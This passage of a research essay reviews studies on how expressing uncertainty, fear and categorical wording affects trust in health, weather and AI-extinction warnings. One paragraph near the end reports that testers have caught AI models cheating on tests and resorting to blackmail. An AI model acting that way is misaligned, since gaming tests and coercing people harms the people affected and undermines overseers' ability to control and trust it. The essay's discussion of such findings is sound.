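Most of the harm comes from expert disagreement, which research papers call consensus uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice suggest that people dislike conflict more than vagueness. They also point out that disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that gives listeners evidence against the claim, because they learn that some experts believe the opposite. A listener who then becomes less sure of the claim is being reasonable, and may trust the speaker as much as before.

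Counting papers gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, instead averaged the sizes of the effects in 43 papers with almost 63,000 participants. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

d = (average rating with the uncertainty − average rating without it) / standard deviation

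Reading about expert disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable to the message, by 0.12 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who hadn't read about the dispute would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who had about 53% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. The effect on credibility was −0.08, which could have been chance. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09. Error ranges and probabilities, which had looked harmless in the earlier review, worsened attitudes by 0.15, but that figure comes from only three studies. None of these kinds of doubt clearly changed what people intended to do.

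So hearing about a dispute seems to make people doubt the claim more than it makes them distrust whoever reports it. The experts who disagree may lose more trust than the person reporting the dispute. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, gives the example of a message in which half the experts link aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half deny any link. Experts who conflict in this way tend to lose credibility compared with experts who all agree that the matter is uncertain.

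Playing down a dispute can backfire too. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment that varied the share of experts said to agree about an environmental policy (60%, 80% or 98%, for example). More agreement raised support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who distrusted them. The distrustful group may have seen near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

### Numbers and words

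The way a speaker expresses doubt also matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website, comparing uncertainty expressed in figures with uncertainty expressed in words. In one experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

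Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55 out of 7 with the estimate alone, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal statement. Across the four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Trust in the figure itself fell more, by 0.55 with the statement and 0.15 with the range. People should trust a figure a little less once they learn it is uncertain, so that loss is not a reason to hide the uncertainty.

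The comparison puts words at a slight disadvantage, because a range shows readers how far wrong the estimate could be. "Somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess, and they guessed that the figure was less certain. The experiments didn't test words like "likely", which give a rough idea of the odds. Gretton and Mastroianni note that advisers sometimes make a worse impression when they say "probably". Very light hedges convey almost no uncertainty. People who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" trusted the figure as much as people who read the number alone, but they also thought it was just as certain.

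In the BBC test, in October 2019, readers were randomly shown one of three versions of a real story about a rise in unemployment. The versions gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain than those who saw only the number, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. This is the most realistic of the five experiments, although the readers had volunteered, mostly trusted the statisticians already, and never saw an explicit verbal statement of doubt.

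Those figures described the past or present, while warnings about AI are forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that included forecasts. In May 2020, the researchers told 2,309 people in Britain either how many people had died of COVID-19 each day in the past week or how many deaths a day to expect in the week ahead. Some of those who saw the forecast of 591 also saw a range, from 371 to 1,081, and others read that there was some uncertainty. Neither addition changed how much people trusted the source of the number, and people trusted the forecasts as much as the current figures. In the team's larger experiment, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the source, but only by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. A range had no clear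 effect on that trust.

Some experiments have found that giving a range reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. Gretton and Mastroianni describe another in which people found a messenger less credible for giving a range for an acne medicine's side effects, although a local doctor who gave a narrow range did not lose credibility. But *Dealing With Uncertain Futures*, a review of research on pandemic forecasts, climate projections and similar models, concludes that lay people handle uncertainty best when it is expressed in numbers. It adds that communicators often leave the numbers out, partly because they misunderstand what their audience needs.

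### Who voices the doubt and who hears it

Speakers may gain trust by pointing out the weaknesses in their own work. In a study of news articles about cancer research, college students rated scientists and journalists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientist behind the research had explained its limits. When researchers repeated the experiment in shopping malls, only the journalists gained trust. Gretton and Mastroianni, who describe both experiments, also mention a scientist who lost trust after calling an estimate of how common long COVID was "of limited significance". They suspect that the doubt was too strong. Listeners may reasonably wonder why someone would announce a result and then dismiss it.

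What the listener already believes can make a larger difference. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked 1,001 Americans whether extreme weather had become more common since 1900. They then told some that hurricanes had become more frequent and others that they hadn't. Some of the messages also admitted that the evidence was uncertain and explained why. Without that admission, people trusted the source much more when the message matched their own view. With it, the gap almost disappeared. If c is how well the evidence fits a person's beliefs, in standard deviations above or below the average, the results imply roughly that

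change in trust from admitting uncertainty = 0.12 − 0.41 × c

When a source admits uncertainty, trust in the source falls by 0.29 standard deviations among people whose beliefs fit the evidence well (c = 1) and rises by 0.53 among people whose beliefs clash with it (c = −1). An experiment on vaccines produced a similar pattern. Opposite reactions like these would cancel out in an average, which may be one reason the pooled studies show so little effect. But van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested figures on immigration, perhaps because their text wasn't controversial enough.

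If warnings about AI work the same way, "everyone dies" will win the most trust from people who already believe it, and a warning with caveats will do better with doubters. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026), a US experiment on articles about brain imaging, suggests that knowledgeable people's trust may depend on whether scientists express about as much uncertainty as those people can tolerate. That would fit Neel Nanda's worry that Yudkowsky and Soares's book would put off thoughtful readers.

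### Losing agreement or an audience

A speaker who admits uncertainty can keep people's trust and still persuade fewer of them. In the hurricane experiment, people who heard that the evidence for an increase was uncertain were less likely to believe in the increase, whatever they had thought before. That is the right response if the evidence is uncertain, but it does harm if the speaker invents or exaggerates the doubt. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports that messages stressing uncertainty about vaccines made people less willing to get vaccinated.

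Expressing uncertainty can also limit how far a message spreads. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to score more than two million Twitter posts about research for how uncertain they sounded. The more uncertain posts got fewer shares. Confident posts might have differed in other ways, such as subject, so the researchers also ran an experiment with posts generated to sound more or less certain. People were again less willing to share the uncertain ones. A campaign that relies on social media may therefore lose some of its audience by adding caveats, even if it loses no trust. This is only a tendency, though, and Coxon's resignation post spread widely although it said only that AI "could" kill us all.

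### The Iraq dossier

Speakers who leave out their caveats may lose trust later. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Its intelligence analysts had warned ministers that they had limited evidence and were relying partly on inference, but the dossier did not make this clear. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also included a claim that Iraqi forces could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but left out that the claim seemed to be about short-range battlefield weapons.

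After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. An official review under Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that the missing warnings were a serious weakness, since readers could have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. The Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the affair had damaged trust in government statements, particularly those based on intelligence that outsiders can't check. When Parliament debated military action in Syria in 2013, after a chemical attack there, the prime minister, David Cameron, told MPs that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote.

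One case can't show how much of the damage came from the missing caveats, because the dossier was also wrong and a war followed. If the weapons had been found, few people would have complained about the dossier's tone. Still, Gretton and Mastroianni describe a vaccine experiment in which an official lost less trust after bad news if the original message had admitted uncertainty. Speakers who leave out caveats are therefore betting that they are right, and people who warn of extinction have unusually little to gain from that bet. Nobody would be left to credit them if they were right, but everyone will notice if the decade ends without Coxon's prediction coming true.

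### Odds that nobody has measured

Most of this research concerns quantities that people have measured or can at least model from recent data. A statistician can put unemployment between 3.7% and 4.1% because the size of the survey determines the likely error. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% range for the odds of AI doom has no survey or calculation behind its two ends. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. A range expresses direct uncertainty, but much of the doubt about AI is indirect. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how people respond when speakers admit this deeper and more subjective kind of doubt.

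Giving figures may therefore do less to preserve trust in someone who warns about AI than in a statistician. Listeners might ask where the 10–20% came from, and trust the speaker less when they learn it wasn't based on data. Or they might mistake the range for a measurement and trust it too much, which would help the speaker persuade them but leave them misinformed. The experiments on unemployment and COVID-19 don't show which is more likely.

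People who warn about AI also have to deal with open disagreement among experts, the kind of uncertainty that has the worst effects in experiments. Gustafson and Rice advise communicators to be cautious about mentioning it, but an honest description of opinion on AI has to include it. Speakers may be able to limit the damage by also reporting what the experts agree on, such as the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that the likelihood of losing control of AI is ambiguous. If the research on conflicting experts applies here, listeners should find a shared admission of uncertainty more credible than a dispute over percentages.

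Recommending precautions might help too. In a Canadian experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people read about a dispute over whether a fictitious micro-organism in tap water was harmful. They trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and advised precautions. The result suggests that a speaker can acknowledge a dispute and still ask people to act without losing their trust, though contaminated water is a far more familiar danger than an AI takeover.

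## What health warnings show

Campaigners have to keep people's trust even if events don't match their warnings, and they have to get people to act. Health researchers have studied both problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they tested how people reacted when a vaccine did worse than its makers or officials had announced. Since the 1950s, they have also tested whether frightening people changes their behavior.

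### When a vaccine disappoints

In December 2020, as Britain began its vaccination programme, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 British adults about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine for *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. One group read only that the vaccine was 90% effective. A second group also read that the true figure was very likely between 83% and 97%, and a third read all of this plus an explanation of why nobody could be exact. Later in the survey, all three groups learned that after a few months of use the vaccine had turned out to be 83% effective, the bottom of the range.

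At first, people who saw the range were as willing to have the vaccine as people who saw only the 90%. After the bad news, they were more willing than those who had seen the single figure. Among people who had seen only the 90%, 84% said the vaccine was less effective than they expected, compared with 61% of those who had seen the range without the explanation. Even so, most people who saw the range were disappointed by a result within it, probably because they had paid more attention to the 90%.

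The range helped keep people willing to have the vaccine but made little difference to how effective they thought it was. In a parallel test, the estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. A range again seemed to help keep people willing, but that result could have been due to chance. Explaining the uncertainty about side effects also made people initially rate the vaccine as slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

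In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%, lower than either announcement had suggested.

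The two groups had begun with equal trust in the representative and equal willingness to have the vaccine. Both fell after the bad news, and each fell 0.34 standard deviations further among people who had heard the confident version. So admitting uncertainty can soften the effect of bad news even when the result falls outside the stated range. But the confident announcement also included a promise that the vaccine would let the government lift restrictions, while the cautious one expressed only a hope that it would, and this more modest claim may have protected trust as much as the range did.

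In both experiments, people heard the bad news within minutes of the original claim. In real life it might come later, when people had forgotten the claim or journalists had reminded them of it. Still, the confident version didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated in either experiment, even before the bad news. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports a third experiment, in which adding uncertainty to a message about vaccines also had no substantial effect on people's intentions.

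A failed prediction may reduce trust in the person who made it more than it changes minds about the subject. After the bad news, the confident representative was trusted 0.34 standard deviations less than the cautious one, but the gap in willingness to have the vaccine was only 0.20 and could have been chance. Batteux and colleagues had earlier found that people lost more trust in investment forecasters who had hidden their uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but didn't withdraw their money. If warnings about AI work the same way, the public might stop listening to someone whose prediction failed but continue to worry about AI.

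The comparison with AI has an important limit, because an extinction warning that proves too strong is usually good news, unlike a vaccine that does worse than promised. People may forgive a needless scare more easily than a broken promise, but we can't tell from the vaccine experiments whether they do.

### Acceptance now or trust later

Admitting drawbacks can do more harm than admitting uncertainty, which did little in those experiments. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. They compared vague reassurance with specific information about a vaccine, sometimes favourable and sometimes not. People given the vague version might read that the side effects were "acceptable", as Stedtnitz and colleagues describe it, while those given the specific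 version might read that the vaccine was less safe than a flu vaccine.

Reading about the drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Officials who want as many people as possible vaccinated this month may therefore be tempted to mention only the vaccine's strengths, but they have a reason to mention its weaknesses too if they will need the public's cooperation in the next pandemic. It's reasonable for people to be less willing to have a vaccine when it has more drawbacks.

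*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two British experiments comparing persuasive texts from official sources with balanced versions, rewritten to give risks as well as benefits, admit uncertainties and state the quality of the evidence. Nearly 2,000 people read either the persuasive or the balanced version of a text about COVID-19 vaccines. They rated the balanced version 5.39 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 5.28, a difference that could have been chance, and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more, and it made them less angry than the persuasive one did. Only the most enthusiastic 14% found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy.

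In the second experiment, on nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but the persuasive text won more support for nuclear power. A message people trust less can apparently still persuade them more, at least straight after they read it. This is the best evidence here for leaving caveats out of a campaign.

Whether that pays in the long run depends on the chance of being caught out. Let g be the extra support that confident wording wins now, l the support it loses if people later see that it was too strong, and q the chance that they will see this. Confident wording wins more support overall only if

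g > q × l

In the two-stage vaccine experiments g was about zero, so confident wording could only lose support. In the nuclear experiment g was positive, so whether confident wording gained or lost support would depend on q. For AI, q varies between warnings. A prediction with a date can visibly fail when the date passes. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction can't clearly fail until someone builds a superintelligence, so they run less risk of losing support this way. But the inequality only measures the number of supporters, and a speaker who overstates the danger misinforms people even if nobody ever finds out.

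People also notice when officials leave things out. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% felt that key information was missing, such as the uncertainties and the harms, and about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand. People aren't always right about why they hold their views, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the 91% figure suggests that caveats need to be clear as well as honest.

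Telling people that the evidence for a claim is weak reduces their trust in it. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a claim less when they were told it came from "low-quality" research than when they were told the research was high-quality or were told nothing about its quality. People seem to assume that evidence is reasonably good unless told otherwise. Listeners would probably, and rightly, also rely less on an estimate of the odds of an AI takeover if the speaker admitted it was a guess.

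### Does frightening people work?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. According to the extended parallel process model, the leading theory of how these messages work, people judge both the threat and what they can do about it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) explains that people who feel threatened and see a way to protect themselves are likely to try to control the danger, for example by booking a vaccination. If they see no way to protect themselves, they are likely to try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

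Efficacy is the belief that one can do something useful, and it has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would work, for example that condoms prevent HIV infection. Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to take the action. If the theory is right, a warning that only describes a terrible threat could do more harm than good.

The largest analysis found no sign of such harm. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, to compare frightening messages with milder ones or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If you randomly picked one person who had seen the frightening message and one who hadn't, the first would be closer to doing what it advised about 58% of the time.

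The messages worked better if they included a statement about efficacy, but were not harmful without one. They also worked better when they asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than when they asked for repeated effort, such as exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even though 89 of the studies used messages that mentioned death. They also tested three predictions from terror management theory about such messages and found support for none. These findings count against the argument that talk of extinction makes people defensive, though a message about one's own death from cancer differs from one about everyone's death.

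Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later separated the effect of telling people that an action works from the effect of telling them that they can take it. Across 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, fear appeals changed intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was 0.35 when people were told that the recommended action worked and 0.18 when they weren't. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no clear difference. But only one of the 84 papers had varied the two kinds of statement independently, so it is too early to conclude that people's confidence in their ability to act doesn't matter.

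The main objection to these averages is that most of the studies measured what people thought or intended, which is easier to change than what they do. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication* (2013), found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the overall effect of fear appeals on behaviour there was 0.11, which could have been chance. Highly frightening messages did change behaviour more when efficacy was high, by 0.31. Peters and colleagues therefore caution against frightening people who don't feel able to protect themselves.

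Six experiments are too few to show that fear appeals fail, but they measured behaviour, the outcome that matters most, and later research has added little evidence about it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw another version.

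People who are already worried can also be hard to frighten further. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment on about 370 people in which a more alarming article about COVID-19 raised the average threat score only from 16.53 to 16.86. Scores for intention to take precautions hardly differed, at 57.99 with the alarming article and 58.12 with the milder one. Many people already worry about losing control of AI, so a more frightening warning might have little effect on them too.

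### What can a frightened listener do about AI?

About 80% of the fear appeals in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis dealt with health, where people can usually protect themselves. Someone who stops smoking protects their own lungs whatever other smokers do. Nobody can avoid an AI takeover by changing their own habits, which makes AI more like pollution. In the same analysis, fear appeals about the environment had an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.27 for smoking and 0.55 for cancer. The environmental figure comes from just 11 comparisons, and the messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to expect results from health warnings to carry over fully to AI.

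The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would work if everyone obeyed it, since a superintelligence that nobody builds can't kill anyone. But a reader can't impose a ban, and may doubt that one more letter to a politician would bring it any closer. To establish response efficacy, a warning therefore has to show how the letter could help lead to the ban. A campaigner could name a bill, say which legislators are undecided, and explain what the bill would stop companies from doing.

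Whether a warning includes a condition can also affect efficacy. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is frightening, but it implies that people will live if nobody builds it. "We are all going to die" implies that nothing can prevent it, so someone who believes it has no reason to support a ban or any other measure. A speaker who thinks the danger is avoidable should say so, however blunt the rest of the warning is.

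### Why cigarette packets can say "Smoking kills"

Cigarette packets carry probably the best-known categorical warning. European Union rules adopted in 2014 require either "Smoking kills" or "Smoking kills – quit now". Neither warning is literally true of every smoker. Researchers who followed more than 34,000 British male doctors for fifty years from 1951 found that smoking killed roughly half of those who never gave it up.

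Few people would call the warning "smoking kills" on a cigarette packet dishonest. Readers understand it much as they understand "mosquitoes spread malaria", as a general truth with plenty of exceptions, so a man who smokes until he is 95 doesn't refute it. The title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to read that way because it specifies how many people die, and it would be false if a few thousand people survived an AI takeover.

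The wording on packets also became blunter as the evidence grew. The first American label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". By the time Europe required "Smoking kills", researchers had spent decades comparing death rates among smokers and non-smokers in many countries. Among the British doctors, lifelong cigarette smokers died about ten years earlier than men who had never smoked. Those who stopped at 60 gained about three of those years, and those who stopped at 30 gained nearly all of them. So "quit now" was advice that researchers had shown to work.

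When the evidence is that strong, a caveat can mislead. Under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that a link between vaccines and autism is possible, though a large body of research has disproved one. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reported in 2026 that psychologists tested the new text on 2,989 American adults and found that it made vaccines seem less safe. Robert Böhm, who led the study, advises officials who communicate uncertainty to explain how it fits with the rest of the research and to recommend a clear action, according to LISAvienna, a life-science network in Vienna.

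Warnings that AI will kill everyone don't rest on settled evidence, and even people who take an AI takeover seriously disagree about whether anyone would survive it. Nobody can compare civilisations that built superintelligence with ones that didn't, as doctors compared smokers with non-smokers. Governments and companies could heed these warnings by not building superintelligence, as smokers can heed a cigarette packet's advice to quit. But a smoker can quit alone, while a ban would need rival countries to cooperate.

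Some other statements about AI come closer to the standard that the packet warnings meet. Testers have repeatedly caught AI models cheating and resorting to blackmail, so a campaigner can say without a caveat that companies don't reliably control what their systems do. This claim is about existing systems, and anyone who doubts it can look at the tests. The claim that this lack of control will lead to extinction is a forecast, so the speaker needs to say how likely they think it is.

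People who fear extinction can reasonably answer that they can't wait for the kind of evidence that doctors had, because it would consist of everyone's death. This is a good reason to warn early and take precautions while the evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Richard Doll, one of the scientists who began the study of British doctors, gave up smoking because of his own early findings, years before American packets carried even a warning that smoking "may be hazardous".

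## What disaster warnings show

Weather forecasters have used blunter wording than "Smoking kills", telling people in named places that a storm would kill them within days if they stayed at home. Forecasters also find out quickly whether a storm did what they expected, so researchers have been able to study what people do after a warning proves wrong.

### "Certain death"

The day before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana and Mississippi in August 2005, the US National Weather Service's New Orleans office warned that people and animals exposed to the winds would "face certain death if struck" by flying debris. Goldsmith, a forecaster who had helped write the wording in advance, reproduces the bulletin in *How NWS Impact Statements Were Used to Communicate Imminent Danger* and thinks the wording may have saved lives. More than 90% of people in greater New Orleans left, but the mayor ordered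 everyone to evacuate the same morning the warning came out, so nobody can tell how many left because of the bulletin.

The bulletin was right partly by luck. Goldsmith, Sharp and colleagues explain in *From the "Statement Heard Around the World" to Hurricane Threats and Impacts* that forecasters based it on Category 5 winds, the strongest class, and left out the storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore. The winds in New Orleans reached only Category 1 or 2, and most of the deaths there came from flooding. Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that without the flood, people might have seen the bulletin as a false alarm.

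Three years later forecasters used the phrase about the surge itself. As Hurricane Ike approached Texas in September 2008, the Weather Service wrote that people who ignored evacuation orders in "single family one or two story homes will face certain death", according to the Houston Press. The Los Angeles Times' *Citing faith and fate, some plan to ride out Ike* quoted the phrase as "may face certain death", which is contradictory. More than a million people left, but roughly 90,000 in three counties stayed. Some were told to write their names on their arms so searchers could identify their bodies. After the storm, Galveston's city manager estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 people were still on the island, according to KPBS's *Galveston Residents Stay Put Despite Devastation* (2008).

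Nearly all of them survived. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ike* (Berg 2009), the official account, attributes 21 deaths in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas directly to the storm, 13 of them in the two Texas counties with the worst surge. As many as 64 more people in Texas died from indirect causes such as electrocution and carbon monoxide. Sixteen people were still missing in 2011. Even if all 16 drowned, adding them to the 13 gives 29 deaths among at least 15,000 people, or about 1 in 500. That rate overstates the danger on the island because some of those people died elsewhere.

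The danger varied greatly from place to place. A seawall protected much of the city of Galveston from the waves, but on the nearby Bolivar Peninsula the surge reached 15 to 20 feet and swept away almost every building in some communities. Several of the people who died there had ignored the first evacuation orders and then found the roads flooded well before the strong winds arrived. The Weather Service's warning of "certain death" was close to the truth for someone in a beach house on Bolivar, but it was addressed to a much larger population.

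The day after landfall, Skoloff (2008), in *Ike's storm surge about half of what was predicted*, reported a maximum surge of about 13.5 feet. Forecasters had warned it could reach 25. The later official figures were higher, partly because several tide gauges had failed during the storm. The Weather Service still decided to change its wording. A team of meteorologists, social scientists and one wind engineer removed words such as "certain" and "will" from some descriptions of what would happen to people, but left the descriptions of damage to buildings largely intact. Someone more confident that AI would take control than that it would kill everyone could likewise speak firmly only about the loss of control.

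### "Unsurvivable"

In August 2020 the National Hurricane Center forecast an "unsurvivable storm surge" from Hurricane Laura (Mansell, Manzo and colleagues, 2020, *Dozens of Louisiana families didn't evacuate Hurricane Laura, official says*). More than half a million people left their homes in Louisiana and Texas (Parker and Gibbens, 2020, *Hurricane Laura inundates Louisiana, Texas*). "Unsurvivable" described the danger to anyone caught in the water, so the forecast could be right even if nobody died. Surveyors could check it afterwards by measuring how high the water had come.

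On the morning after Hurricane Laura made landfall, Louisiana's governor told CNN that the storm surge had been less dangerous than predicted, National Geographic (2020) reported. Most of the American press emphasised a nine-foot reading from one station near the coast, and critics accused the National Hurricane Center of raising too much alarm. Oman Observer's *Louisiana avoided Laura's 'wall of water'* (2020) reports the Center's reply that the wall of water did arrive, about 15 miles east of where forecasters had expected the storm to land. Laura had shifted course at the last moment, which probably saved the city of Lake Charles. The Center later put the peak surge at 12 to 18 feet above the ground. Louisiana's health department attributed more than two dozen deaths to the storm, most of them from generator fumes, heat and falling trees.

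If governments heed the warning "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", our survival won't refute it. But surveyors could measure Laura's surge in towns that everyone had left, and no such measurement would be possible for a superintelligence that was never built. Even with good measurements, people at first accused forecasters of exaggerating both hurricanes. People who prevent an AI catastrophe should expect the same accusation and will have less evidence to answer it.

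### Does the strongest wording work?

For *Storm surge and "certain death"* (2010), Morss and Hayden interviewed 49 residents of the Texas coast about five weeks after Hurricane Ike. About 20% said the statement had helped persuade them to leave, and close to 30% had never heard it, according to UCAR's *We only talked to survivors* (2011). One man said it had made him stay, to prove it wrong. Morss and Hayden thought that others, who strongly disliked the statement, might pay less attention to future warnings because of it. Hayden pointed out that they could interview only survivors, so they could not hear from anyone who had dismissed the statement and drowned.

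Experiments can better separate the effect of a warning's wording from that of everything else people heard. *Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages* (Morss, Demuth and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that asked 255 people in Miami-Dade County's evacuation zones to imagine a Category 4 hurricane two days away. Some read that the surge would be "extremely violent, destructive, and deadly" and that "you may die" if they stayed in an area at risk. Those who read this rated their likelihood of leaving at 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.4 among those who didn't, but they also found the information more overblown and its source less reliable.

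A larger experiment found smaller effects. *Is storm surge scary?* (Morss, Cuite and colleagues, 2018) tested messages on 1,716 people in coastal areas of Connecticut, New Jersey and New York that Hurricane Sandy had affected. A message stressing the risk of injury and death raised the average likelihood of leaving from 4.87 to 5.15 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised agreement that the information was overblown, from 3.17 to 3.35. A less personal message about damage to homes and neighbourhoods raised the likelihood of leaving by about as much, from 4.84 to 5.16, without making the information seem significantly more overblown. Neither message changed how reliable people found the source or how much they would trust it in future.

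These results give some support to both sides of the argument about AI warnings. Frightening wording made people more willing to act, and in the larger study it didn't reduce trust in the speaker. But describing the damage worked equally well, without the small increase in disbelief that frightening wording caused. Wording also made little difference compared with experience. People who had left home before Sandy arrived rated their likelihood of leaving again at 6.37, against 4.81 for everyone else. Warnings about an AI takeover can't draw on similar experience, because nobody has escaped one.

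Strong wording may be most useful when people would otherwise underrate a danger. In one experiment in *Fear Language in a Warning Is Beneficial to Risk Perception*, it had the most influence when the hurricane was weakening. Strong wording could therefore help warnings about AI, which many people don't see as an immediate threat. But *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, a field experiment during real bad weather, found that people changed their behaviour more when the event was closer in time, and that describing its likely impacts made no difference. Vivid wording may do little to move people if the danger still seems years away.

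### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

For many years about three in four American tornado warnings were false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed. Researchers measure this with the false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado / all warnings

The most worrying finding is that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported this in 2009 after comparing almost two decades of tornadoes and allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher.

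That study counted deaths, which matter more than survey answers, but it couldn't show what people did when a warning came. Surveys on that question have had conflicting results. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. People's opinions about accuracy partly reflected how accurate their local warnings had been.

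The same year, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but didn't think their false alarm rate was higher. People also disagreed about what a false alarm was. If they don't notice the extra false alarms, it is hard to see how those alarms could have made them cynical. They might respond to experience without keeping count, or those counties might differ in some other way.

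In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common said they were more likely to take shelter.

The evidence from hurricanes is mixed too. Many residents of Beaumont, Texas, fled Hurricane Gustav, which missed the city. Less than two weeks later, half the city stayed for Hurricane Ike, according to officials cited by ABC13. Those who stayed might have stopped believing the warnings, or run out of money for motels. South Carolina ordered people off its coast twice in the summer of 1996, for hurricanes that both came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents afterwards and found that the first false alarm had little effect on their decisions about the second storm.

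False alarms probably do make some people less willing to act, but the effect is so small or variable that some studies don't find it. This offers little reassurance to campaigners who warn about AI. Tornado warnings keep some credibility because one in four is followed by a tornado, and people see the wreckage on the news. Warnings of extinction can never build up that kind of record, so if a campaigner's predictions keep failing, as they have for some climate campaigners who named a deadline, listeners have no successes to set against the failures.

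### Why a good warning can usually be wrong

A false alarm isn't always a mistake. Suppose a town can salt its roads for $1,000, and that an icy night on unsalted roads costs it $6,000. It should salt whenever

p × L > C

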